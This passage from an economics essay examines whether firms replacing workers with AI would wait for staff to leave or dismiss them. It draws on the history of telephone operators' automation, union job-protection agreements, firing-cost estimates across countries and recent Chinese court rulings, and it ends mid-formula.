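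Webb adds that older workers stay in a shrinking occupation while young people choose something else, and he calls this by far the most important effect on individuals. He makes an exception for older workers in a town whose one large employer closes, and says they often take lasting pay cuts of about 25%. If Webb is right, employers have often followed something close to hiring-only adoption without being required to.

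### Telephone operators

In 1920, an American who wanted to make a call usually asked an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network through regional companies. It was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its workforce. Most of them were young white women born in the country, and many did not stay long. Internal AT&T memos put turnover at up to 40% a year. That is 3.3% a month, the same as the American average for all jobs in 2025. A company that wanted to keep 100 operators therefore had to hire about 40 a year. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that 13.7% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. (Gross also wrote the study of tractors.)

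Mechanical switching replaced the operator with a dial on the telephone and machinery at the exchange. Engineers converted an exchange in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the manual switchboards and connecting the new equipment. In cities of up to 100,000 people, one such *cutover* usually converted the whole city. AT&T expected the machines to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. Some operators had to stay to handle long-distance calls, information requests and emergencies.

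The cutover took one night, but preparations took two to three years. At a turnover rate of 40% a year, the single-rate formula implies that between 55% and 70% of the operators would have left in that time. The company had to fill their posts because calls still had to be connected by hand until the last evening. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that exchanges needed a transitional workforce in the final months, for jobs that would end at the cutover. A telephone company could thus have made most of its reductions through turnover if it filled vacancies with temporary staff.

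Feigenbaum and Gross searched AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of cutovers to dial. They used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare about 2,850 small and medium-sized cities, 261 of which had a cutover by 1940. Similar places often changed at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so they allowed for different trends by city size. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50% to 80% and did not recover.

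### What happened to the operators who already had jobs

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years and compared each, where possible, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. The table gives their results by the operator's age at the start of the decade.

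| Age at the start | Still an operator after ten years, city without a cutover | Change if the city had a cutover | Change in the chance of having any paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 17% | −5 points | −4 points |
| 21 to 25 | 25% | −7 points | −3 points |
| 26 and over | 40% | −14 points | −7 points |
| All ages | 25% | −9 points | −4 points |

The first column shows how much more likely operators were than the matched women to be operators ten years later. Few of the matched women had become operators, so this difference is close to the share of operators who stayed in the job. The effects on paid work are uncertain for the two younger groups.

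Of every 100 operators, about 75 would have left the occupation within ten years without any new machinery. A cutover removed about nine more, and 16 remained. Ordinary departures therefore account for roughly nine in ten of the women who left, but this count understates dismissals. A woman whom the company let go in 1925, and who would have left to get married in 1927, is counted as an ordinary departure.

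The table also shows that a single turnover rate describes an occupation poorly. If every operator had had the same 40% chance of leaving each year, fewer than 2% would have remained after ten years, but a quarter did. The 40% was the top of the range, and some women may have left and come back, but some clearly made a career of the switchboard. Those women were the most likely to be employed there at the cutover.

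Older operators also lost the most, which is the opposite of what Webb describes. More than half of the operators aged 26 and over whom the cutover displaced were no longer working at the end of the decade. Few operators of any age found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard. Those who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation than before, and their occupations paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators in cities without a cutover. Older operators were also more likely to move away.

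Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report by the Department of Labor's Women's Bureau on 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. That leaves 27 without a job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and earned less than before.

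### How the occupation grew older

National figures are closer to Webb's account. Census counts show that the workforce of operators in the telephone industry went from young to middle-aged in a decade.

| Year | Operators | Young white American-born women | Married operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% | 8% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69% | 12% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% | 23% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28% | 40% |

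Between 1930 and 1940, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Telephone companies had largely stopped recruiting girls from school. Part of the increase among older women came from operators who were young in 1930 and stayed in the job. Another part came about because the remaining work included long-distance and emergency calls, which required more experience than local ones.

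Total employment fell much less than the spread of the machines would suggest. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, yet there were more operators than in 1920. Webb dates the peak in operator numbers to 1920, but the census counted 47,000 more in 1930, and ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an engineering history wiki, puts the peak in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000. The network grew so fast that AT&T needed more operators even as it automated its exchanges. Webb gives a similar account of bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the staff of each branch, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and total teller employment rose.

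When the number of operators fell after the war, the unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating "technological unemployment". The company replied that most of the lost jobs were due to normal turnover and retirement, because it had not replaced the women who left. Both sides may have been right. The linked censuses stop in 1940, before this dispute, but in the earlier period most operators left for ordinary reasons, and the switch to dial service still ended the careers of many who would have stayed.

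### The young women who would have been operators

Girls leaving school in a city after its cutover could no longer get the job that many of their older sisters had taken. Hiring-only adoption would shut out everyone looking for work in the same way, so what happened to these later cohorts matters as much as what happened to the incumbents.

Feigenbaum and Gross found almost no change in the share of young women who worked, studied or married. Among working young women, the share who were telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were secretaries or typists rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs with similar pay, while those under 21 more often took lower-paid jobs as waitresses.

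The operator jobs that disappeared were equal to about 0.7% of all young women in these cities, and the margin of error on the employment rate is slightly larger than that. The data best fit a full recovery in employment, but they cannot quite rule out that most of the lost jobs were never made up. The only evidence on wages comes from the 1940 census, which shows no clear decline, although a change of 10% in either direction could have gone undetected.

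Other employers seem to have hired the young women whom the exchanges no longer needed. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Doctors, for example, began to hire medical stenographers. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain this growth, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover. But in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a cutover.

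The operators' history is encouraging about automation that replaces one occupation at a time. About one in 25 jobs held by young white American-born women was as an operator, and the other jobs remained open to people. If AI filled vacancies in most occupations at once, people would lose typing jobs as well as operator jobs, and new kinds of work would help only if people did them better than AI or employers preferred people for them.

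### Why AT&T took until 1978

Each telephone exchange switched from manual to dial service in minutes, but converting the whole country took most of a century. Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the first 30 years of delay came partly from poor machines and partly from how much else depended on the operator. She timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number, and dealt with faults. Telephones, directories, prices and buildings were all designed for a system with operators. Callers in large cities asked for a number by giving the name of the exchange and four digits, but they couldn't dial a name. AT&T therefore printed letters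 next to the numbers on the dial, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange. It also had to teach millions of customers to place their own calls and persuade regulators to approve new rates.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why a firm in this position may automate nothing. The firm carries out n activities, such as billing and customer service. Each activity involves its own task and one shared task, here switching calls. When people do everything, each activity costs 1 − β, where β is the saving from using the same kind of technology for both tasks. Automating only the shared task saves α/2 on every activity but loses β, because the machine does not fit the manual work around it, so the change can save money only if α/2 is greater than β. Automating everything saves α and keeps β, but the firm pays the fixed cost of automation n + 1 times instead of once. A machine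 that is only slightly better than the workers therefore goes unused. In the model's terms, Patel expects β to matter little for AI, because an AI worker would read the same messages and files as the people around it.

After 1919, market size mattered most for when a city got mechanical switching. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became far more complicated in large cities, and machines saved the most there. By 1940, AT&T or another company had converted at least part of the telephone service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it was converted. AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly does not seem to explain the delay, since the state-owned services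 in Britain and Australia took from 1912 to 1976 and from 1912 to 1991, respectively.

Turnover did not constrain this national timetable. Operators left quickly enough to empty most switchboards within a few years, and the timing of cutovers was unrelated to how many young women in a city had jobs. A shortage of openings could have mattered only in the last two or three years before each cutover, and the telephone companies did not let it delay the cutover.

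### Routine jobs since the 1970s

The operators' case covers one occupation with one dominant employer. Economists have also studied a much broader group, *routine* jobs, in which a worker follows well-defined procedures. Routine manual jobs include production, construction and transport work, and routine cognitive jobs include sales and office work. Many middle-wage jobs are routine, and software and industrial machines have taken over a good part of them. Others have moved abroad, so automation did not cause every loss.

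Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, asked whether routine jobs declined because fewer people entered them or because more people left. They used the monthly survey of American households from 1976 to 2012. Because it interviews most households several months in a row, they could calculate how often people moved each month between four kinds of job, unemployment and being outside the labor force. The share of people aged 16 to 75 with routine jobs fell from a peak of 36.1% to 27.0% at the end of 2012. The share with routine manual jobs fell from 20.2% to 12.2%.

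The method is a series of what-if calculations. Cortes and colleagues returned one set of monthly rates to its level before the decline, let all the others change as they really did, and worked out how many routine jobs there would have been. Three changes together account for nearly two thirds of the fall:

- Unemployed people became less likely to move into a routine job.
- People outside the labor force, such as students and parents at home, became less likely to do so.
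- People in routine jobs became more likely to leave the labor force.

Two of the three changes reduced entry into routine jobs. If unemployed people had kept finding routine jobs at the old rate, 17% of the decline up to 2007 and 37% of the decline up to 2012 would not have happened. In routine manual jobs, lower entry from outside the labor force accounts for about another 9% and 18%. The third change, more workers leaving the labor force, mattered mainly before 2007. A rise in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed is not among the three main causes.

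This supports the view that occupations shrink mostly because employers hire less. Young people's behavior changed the most, as Webb would expect. Changes in the makeup of the population, such as age and education, explain at most 30% of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10% in routine cognitive ones. But a fall in entries can also reflect layoffs. About half of the effect of unemployment comes from people whose last job was itself routine and who could no longer get back into one, and many of them had presumably been laid off. If a factory lays off 50 machinists in a slump and calls back 30 in the recovery, the statistics record a normal layoff followed by weak hiring, even though the other 20 lost their jobs because of the employer's decision. The timing of such losses depends on when firms dismiss people.

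The calculations also leave out direct moves from one job to another, because a 1994 change in the survey makes the earlier figures unreliable. The omitted moves would include a clerk becoming a nurse without being unemployed in between, and many departures under hiring-only adoption.

David Autor and David Dorn looked for the same process in workers' ages. Their 2009 article *This Job Is "Getting Old"* starts from the idea that occupations usually grow by hiring young people and shrink by hiring fewer of them, so the average age of workers in a shrinking occupation should rise. American data from 1980 to 2005 matched this prediction. Average age is easy to measure without tracking individual workers, which makes it a useful early sign that employers have stopped filling vacancies.

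A rising average age is weaker evidence about dismissals. Many American employers lay off their newest workers first, so an occupation can also age because young workers lost their jobs. The telephone exchanges suggest a third possible cause, which is that the tasks left after automation suit experienced staff. The average age rises in all three cases, but turnover limits the pace only when employers cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave.

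### Agreements that protected the incumbents

In a few industries, written rules from unions or arbitrators required employers to wait for at least some incumbents to leave. These rules are the closest thing to real tests of hiring-only adoption.

In October 1960, the West Coast longshoremen's union, the ILWU, and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers won the right to bring in machines, lift heavier loads and cut crews that the old rules had kept larger than the work required. In return, they promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of the new methods. Until mid-1966, they also paid about $5 million a year into a fund that guaranteed the men's weekly earnings and encouraged them to retire. A man with 25 years of service received $7,920 if he retired at 65, or could retire at 62 and draw the money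 monthly.

The employers never had to use the earnings guarantee, because cargo kept growing. Output per hour rose by about 40% in five years, mostly through bigger loads and smaller crews, since containers were still rare. In 1966 the two sides dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000, which gave older men a stronger reason to retire. The promise did not cover partly registered and casual workers, who got work only after the fully registered men had theirs, so employers could cut these workers' hours at once. The docks were therefore an easy test of the limit that turnover sets, because demand was rising and employers could give less work to those outside the promise if there was a shortfall.

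The railroads' dispute was harder because the job had lost most of its purpose. A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but union contracts kept a fireman in the cab. In August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration to prevent a national strike, and that November the arbitrators allowed the railroads to do without firemen on about 90% of freight and yard crews. They divided the incumbents by length of service:

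- Railroads could dismiss men with less than two years' service, with severance pay.
- Men with between two and ten years kept their posts until the railroad offered them a comparable job, and lost their place if they refused it.
- Men with ten years or more stayed until they retired, quit or won promotion.

About 18,000 firemen's jobs disappeared in the two years after the award took effect in 1964, far more than retirements alone could have removed. The rapid losses came from the first two groups. The arbitrators had applied something like hiring-only adoption to the long-serving men alone, whose jobs would have opened most slowly. After the award expired, the dispute continued until 1972, when the union and the railroads agreed to phase out the remaining firemen's jobs through attrition.

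New York's newspaper printers won the strongest guarantee. Their union had shut the city's papers for 114 days in 1962–63, and the publishers could not install computerized typesetting without its consent. In 1974 the *Times* and the *Daily News* signed an 11-year contract that gave about 1,800 printers jobs for life and let the papers automate as they liked. The *Times* set its last page in hot metal in July 1978, but the printers could stay on the payroll for as long as they chose. The papers offered them bonuses for early retirement, and later buyouts, to get them to leave sooner.

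A rule that protects existing workers need not slow the use of a technology such as AI. It can delay only the savings, if the employer pays for both the machines and people with little left to do. The newspaper publishers accepted that because the alternative was no agreement and possibly no newspaper. Strict hiring-only adoption, in which employers use AI in a post only once it is empty, would be slower than what the printers agreed to.

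Lifetime job guarantees also last only as long as the employer can pay for them. The *Daily News* went bankrupt in the early 1990s, and in 1992 the courts let it abandon the printers' contract so that a buyer could take over the paper. By then, 18 years of attrition and buyouts had still not removed all the printers.

### Wapping

In London, Rupert Murdoch's News International instead dismissed thousands of workers at once. It published *The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *The Sun* and the *News of the World*, and its print unions had resisted computerized typesetting for years. The company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, and recruited people to run it with help from the electricians' union. When talks with the print unions failed in January 1986, more than 5,000 workers went on strike. The company dismissed them all and was printing its papers at Wapping within days.

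British law at the time let an employer dismiss strikers without facing claims for unfair dismissal, provided it dismissed all of them. The strike therefore removed most of the cost of dismissing the old workforce. Pickets stood outside the plant for about a year, and the unions gave up in February 1987. The strikers received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

The New York publishers in 1974 and News International in 1986 wanted much the same technology, and both faced printers who could stop the presses. But News International had a second plant with trained staff, so a strike could no longer stop its papers. Building that plant took a lot of money and months of secrecy. An AI able to do a whole job would let an ordinary employer keep operating through a strike for the price of a subscription.

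## When firms dismiss workers instead of waiting for them to leave

Most employers that could replace staff with AI will not get the opportunity that the Wapping strike gave News International. They will have to compare what they save by replacing a worker today with what they lose by dismissing her. If the saving is larger, turnover no longer limits how fast they replace workers.

### The firm's calculation

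Suppose a clerk costs her employer w a month in wages, benefits and payroll taxes, and AI could do the same work for c. Dismissing her today saves w − c a month. The employer should count that saving only for the months in which she would otherwise have stayed, because once she left, AI could take her post without any dismissal. Let s be the chance that she leaves of her own accord in any month, and r the monthly discount rate, which makes a dollar saved later worth less than a dollar saved now. The savings are then worth

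∫₀^∞ (w − c) e^(−(r + s)t) dt = (w − c)/(r + s),

and dismissal pays if this exceeds the firing cost F.

Only attrition counts toward s, which was 2.2% a month in the United States in 2025. With a discount rate r of 0.8% a month, or about 10% a year, r + s is 3%. If the clerk costs $8,000 a month and the AI $2,000, dismissing her saves $6,000 a month, which is worth $6,000/0.03, or $200,000. If firing her cost six months' pay, or $48,000, the employer would recover it in eight months.

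A much smaller saving would be enough. If F equals m months of the worker's cost, dismissal pays when

(w − c)/w > m(r + s).

With m at 6, the right-hand side is 18%, so AI that cost anything less than $6,560 a month would justify dismissing the clerk.

Six months' pay is a reasonable figure for severance at a large American company. Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog, reports that Microsoft spent $800 million on severance when it laid off 10,000 people in January 2023. That is $80,000 each, or 5.9 months of the company's median pay. The full cost of firing them was higher because it also included lost know-how and damaged morale.

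Whether a firm does better to dismiss a worker or wait depends heavily on how long the worker would otherwise have stayed. In the table, the firing cost stays at six months' pay, and the departure rates for fast-turnover and long-held jobs come from the two-group model of the labor market. Those rates include layoffs, so they slightly overstate how quickly workers would leave on their own.

| Worker | Chance of leaving each month | Value of dismissing now, at a saving of $6,000 a month | Smallest saving that justifies dismissal |
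|---|---|---|---|
| In a job that turns over fast | 10% | $56,000 | 65% |
| Average | 2.2% | $200,000 | 18% |
| In a long-held job | 0.82% | $370,000 | 10% |
| Certain to retire in two years | None until then | $131,000 | 27% |
| Certain to retire in six months | None until then | $35,000 | Over 100% |

Even if the AI were free, an employer would wait for a clerk who retires in six months if firing the clerk cost more than the remaining wages. At the same firing cost, the employer has the strongest reason to dismiss workers who would otherwise stay for decades, because it would save the most in wages. Turnover would therefore limit replacement least in long-held jobs, where waiting for workers to leave would take longest.

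A firing cost that grows with service can protect long-serving workers. A worker in a long-held job needs a firing cost of about 11 months' pay to be as safe from dismissal as the average worker with a firing cost of six months' pay. If she had 20 years of service and severance were a month's pay for each year, AI would have to save 32% of the cost of employing her before the firm would dismiss her instead of waiting for her to leave.

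### Reasons to keep the worker for now

The employer can also decide month by month. Keeping the clerk for another month means giving up $6,000 in savings. In return, the employer keeps the use of the $48,000 for that month and has a 2.2% chance that she will leave, in which case it would not have to pay. Together, these benefits are worth 3% of $48,000, or $1,440. Any other benefit of waiting adds to that amount.

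Lost know-how can add a lot to the cost of firing. If only the clerk knows which customers pay late and which invoices need a phone call first, the AI might make mistakes costing $5,000 a month for a year. The firing cost would then be $108,000, and the AI would have to save 40% of her cost instead of 18%. Employers may find ways to keep a worker's know-how after the worker leaves. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) mentions reports of a company in Shandong province that used an AI replica of a former employee to carry on his tasks.

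The cost of damaged morale is harder to estimate. Dismissals frighten the remaining workers, and some will quit. This does the firm little harm if AI can do their jobs too, since it gains vacancies without paying severance. But it is costly if the firm loses engineers or sales managers it still needs, and people with good outside offers are likely to leave first.

Doubt about the quality of the AI is probably the strongest reason to wait at present, given how the leading models did in Epoch AI's tests. Suppose the firm must spend $50,000 to recruit and train someone else if the AI fails after the clerk has gone. The firm then gains $152,000 by dismissing her at once if the AI works and loses $98,000 if it does not, so immediate dismissal is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 39%. But the firm could run the AI beside her for six months and dismiss her only if the AI did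 well. The trial would cost about $11,000 in AI fees and, if the AI worked, about $25,000 in delayed gains. Immediate dismissal is better than the trial only if the chance of success is above about 70%.

Falling AI prices also favor waiting, though not for long. Suppose AI for the clerk's job costs $7,500 a month now and the price halves every year. The savings over her expected stay are worth $181,000, far more than the firing cost. The employer should still wait, because replacing her now would save $500 this month, while waiting a month is worth $1,440. It should dismiss her once the price falls to $6,560, in about ten weeks.

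One-time costs matter more. If connecting the AI to the firm's files and software costs $20,000, and this falls by 3% a month as the tools improve, waiting another month saves a further $760. The AI would then have to save about 28% of the clerk's cost.

### How workplaces shrink

American employers have long cut staff both by dismissing workers and by waiting for them to leave. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2011), in *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time*, combined each workplace's monthly JOLTS responses from 2001 to 2010 into quarterly observations, more than 277,000 in all. They then compared hires, quits and layoffs at workplaces that were growing or shrinking at different speeds.

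At workplaces that shrank by less than 20% in a quarter, quits outnumbered layoffs. Quits rose as the cuts got deeper, but only to about 20% of staff in a quarter. At workplaces that shrank by more than 20%, layoffs made up most of the departures. Most shrinking workplaces shrink by less than 20% in a quarter. In 2006, workplaces that cut staff by up to 10% in a quarter employed 28.0% of workers, while those with deeper cuts, including closures, employed 12.6%.

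Workers quit failing workplaces at well above the normal rate. The highest quarterly rate that Davis and colleagues observed was about three times ordinary attrition, which is 2.2% a month, or about 6.5% a quarter. They call this rise in quits the "abandon-ship" effect. One explanation is that struggling employers pay less and cannot match outside offers. An employer that cuts jobs because AI is cheaper may be in excellent financial health, so its workers would have less reason to quit unless they expected to lose their own jobs next.

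To have AI do half its jobs within a year, a firm would have to reduce its human staff by roughly 16% a quarter. That is below the 20% maximum but more than twice ordinary attrition, and to do it without dismissals the firm could not replace anyone who left. In practice, shrinking workplaces still hire for some posts. Quits can therefore make up most departures even where the employer also lays people off, so cuts below 20% can still involve dismissals.

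By contrast, research on France that Davis and colleagues cite found that workplaces adjusted employment mainly by changing how many people they hired, even when they were shrinking. This is close to hiring-only adoption, as one would expect in a country where dismissing workers is expensive.

### How the law changes the cost

American law adds little to F. Most private employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, such as race or union activity. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. Even if a firm pays its staff to stay home for those 60 days, the law adds only about two months' pay to F, which raises the saving needed to justify dismissing an average worker by six percentage points.

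Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file layoff notices whether automation was a reason. A U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Publicity might embarrass firms, but neither measure requires them to pay dismissed workers anything.

European employers pay much more to dismiss workers. Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, estimated the cost from the accounts of listed companies, using layoffs of more than 100 people. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, reported a cost of €140 million for 500 job cuts in Germany in 2024, or €280,000 per job. That is 50 months of the company's average salary. Coatanlem and Coste averaged such cases by country, weighting larger layoffs more heavily. The last two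 columns of the table apply the dismissal rule to these averages, first for a worker with average American attrition and then for one in a long-held job.

| Country | Layoff plans counted | Cost per worker (months of pay) | Smallest saving, average worker | Smallest saving, long-held job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 10% | 5% |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 21% | 11% |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 30% | 16% |
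| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 54% | 29% |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 93% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | 93% | 50% |
| France | 15 | 38 | 114% | 62% |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 156% | 84% |
| Spain | 12 | 63 | 189% | 102% |

A figure above 100% means that the employer should wait even if the AI costs nothing. Europeans tend to stay longer in their jobs, so the last column is the better guide for most of the continent. By those figures, an employer would dismiss a long-serving worker only if AI cut the cost of the job by at least half in Germany, or 11% in the United States.

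Costs vary widely within each country. In Spain, they ranged from 2 months of pay at the solar company Holaluz to 157 at Vodafone, and in the United States from 3 months at Dropbox to 16 at Paramount. Older companies with unions and long-serving staff pay the most. Coatanlem and Coste say that, in their business experience, 24 to 30 months would be typical for Italy. That is about half of what they measured, perhaps because banks and former state utilities dominate the Italian cases. Their estimates could be too high, since they favor looser rules on dismissing high earners and companies have some incentive to overstate such costs in their accounts. But the errors would have to be very large to close the four-to-one gap between Germany and the United States.

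Required procedures add to the cost of layoffs. Large companies in Germany, France, Italy and several other countries must negotiate with unions or works councils over the size and timing of a layoff, who is dismissed, and the severance, according to Conversable Economist. German employers must also consider length of service, age and dependants when choosing whom to dismiss for business reasons, which tends to protect the workers most at risk under the dismissal rule.

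China has gone furthest in deciding whether AI is a lawful reason for dismissal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract because of a "major change in the objective circumstances", and the question is whether adopting AI counts as one. In a case that the Beijing authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled for a map data collector who had lost his job to AI. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt the technology to stay competitive and could not pass the risk on to its staff.

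A court in Hangzhou reached the same result in April 2026. According to eHangzhou, Zhou earned 25,000 yuan ($3,640) a month checking the output of AI models, until models took over the checking. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that a major change meant something like a merger or relocation, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. It also noted that the company was neither downsizing nor in operational difficulty (Fortune, 2026), so an employer in real difficulty might still win.

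These rulings make dismissal more expensive but don't forbid it. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a Guangzhou case in which the court awarded a graphic designer 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 he had received in severance. Zhou's employer had offered him 311,695 yuan, or about 12 months' pay, before the case began, so it evidently thought replacing him was worth at least that much. Normal severance under Chinese law is a month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is generally twice that. A worker with ten years' service would get 20 months' pay, slightly more than the British average in the table.

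Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, told the broadcaster that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in rigorously enforcing its labor laws. A worker who doesn't sue gets whatever the employer offers. Still, the rulings have drawn attention in Europe. Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at a Munich office, said colleagues in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain had asked about the Beijing case because they were seeing more disputes like it.

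### Do recessions concentrate replacement?

Employers may put off dismissals in good years and make them all at once in a slump, because a slump shifts several terms in the calculation in favor of dismissal. People quit less when jobs are scarce, so attrition (s) falls. If it dropped from 2.2% to 1.5% a month, the saving needed to justify dismissing an average worker would fall from 18% to 14%. Layoffs also do less damage to a firm's reputation when every firm is making them, and a business with few orders loses less output while it reorganizes. Davis and colleagues found that among employers shrinking at the same rate, the quarterly quit rate was several percentage points lower in the 2008–2009 recession than in 2006, so employers had to lay off more people to make the same cut.

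In 2012 the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued that nearly all the losses of routine jobs since the 1980s had come in recessions, and that the jobs did not return afterward. This would explain why American recoveries had become "jobless". Employment grew by more than 5% on average in the first two years of the recoveries of the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than 1% in those since the 1990s.

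*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2015) supports the argument with quarterly data on American occupations from 1976 to 2013. The occupations fall into two groups that roughly match routine and non-routine work, and both groups began to move differently with the business cycle around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions. The timing is consistent with the argument, but a statistical break around 1990 does not show what caused it.

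Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with cities that it hit less. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, especially for routine office jobs. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, and the cities and firms where requirements rose also invested more in equipment. Hershbein and Kahn doubt that the result is explained by employers becoming choosier when many good people are out of work. The persistence of the difference supports their view, because unemployment was back to about 5% by late 2015.

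Even so, job advertisements show what employers wanted when they hired again, not why they had dismissed people. A firm might lay off 20 clerks because its orders collapsed, then buy software in the recovery and hire eight better-trained people to use it. That firm did not dismiss anyone in order to automate, but it automated some posts when it would otherwise have refilled them. This is hiring-only adoption in which a recession creates many vacancies at once, and it could speed up AI's spread even among employers that would never dismiss a worker to make room for it.

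Foote and Ryan (2014), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, doubt that automation is needed to explain the losses of routine jobs. In their record of American employment by occupation, which goes back to 1947, routine manual jobs rose and fell sharply with the economy throughout, even long before industrial robots, because so many of them are in manufacturing and construction. Routine office jobs became more sensitive to recessions over time, but so did managerial and professional jobs, which had benefited from technology.

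The harder objection to the claim that computers and robots caused jobless recoveries comes from other countries. If they did, they should have done so wherever firms used them. In *Jobless Recoveries*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) studied 71 recoveries in 28 industries and 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985 than before, and industries with much routine work did no worse in the later recoveries than in the earlier ones. In the United States, those industries did worse in the later recoveries. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American firms may adopt technology differently, or that longer unemployment benefits slowed the recovery.

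Firing costs are another possible explanation. Dismissing a worker costs about seven months' pay in the United States and 31 months' pay in Germany, so a slump gives American employers a much better opportunity to replace people. Denmark would be a good test because dismissal costs even less there than in the United States, but an average across 17 countries cannot show whether firing costs are the explanation. The evidence therefore supports the claim for the United States since about 1990 and gives little reason to expect the same in most of Europe. AI has not yet been through a severe American recession.

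### Competition and financial distress

Competition can force owners to dismiss workers when they would rather wait for them to leave. Suppose a firm charges customers $9,000 a month for work that its clerk does for $8,000, and a rival using AI at $2,000 a month starts offering the same work for $6,000. Before the rival arrived, the firm earned $1,000 a month by keeping the clerk and would have earned $7,000 by replacing her with AI. Once the firm matches the rival's price, it loses $2,000 a month if it keeps her and earns $4,000 if it replaces her. Replacing her improves the firm's monthly result by $6,000 in both cases, but after the price cut the owner can no longer keep her out of loyalty or habit without losing money. A public agency or a regulated monopoly can keep workers for those reasons for much longer.

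Financial distress can make a firm either more or less likely to dismiss workers. A firm short of cash discounts the future heavily. If its discount rate rises to 4% a month, AI has to save 37% of the average worker's cost before dismissal is worthwhile, because the firm must spend $48,000 now and wait eight months to recover it. A company with five months of cash left can't do that. However, it may be able to cut the firing cost, since American employers generally don't have to pay severance, and a bankruptcy court can release a firm from its promises, as happened to the *Daily News* printers. Workers, judges and the public are also more likely to accept financial trouble as a justification for dismissals. Distress probably leads to dismissals mostly when a firm expects to survive and its lenders are pressing for lower costs.

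Putting these together, employers are most likely to dismiss people for AI when:

- AI can do the whole job, or enough of the work of a large group that some of its members can go, and the firm has already watched it do so.
- The saving, as a share of the worker's cost, is greater than the firing cost in months of pay multiplied by r + s. For an average American worker that means roughly a fifth.
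- The workers would otherwise stay for many years, and severance does not rise much with service.
- The firm wants to cut staff by much more than 6% or 7% in a quarter.
- Orders have fallen, so there is less work to disrupt and few people are quitting.
- A competitor already sells the same work at a price that does not cover human wages.
- The firm can pay the severance up front, or can avoid paying it.

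If AI became good enough, many firms could meet the conditions about their own finances and rivals within a year or two. The legal conditions vary by country and change slowly.

### The cost that falls on other workers

The firing cost covers only what the employer loses. It leaves out what happens to the dismissed worker after her severance runs out, and how she affects others who are looking for work or retraining. The research that Davis and colleagues cite found that about 90% of laid-off workers become unemployed, compared with fewer than 20% of those who quit. Replacing workers by dismissing them therefore leaves far more of them unemployed than replacing them as they leave.

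Levy Yeyati put a price on the queue in November 2026. In the model, AI eventually automates 35% of work, whatever the speed. Displaced workers retrain before they move to a new job, and the number who can do so each year is limited by the supply of instructors, places and counseling. If U workers are waiting and the system can handle at most Z a year, then

Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

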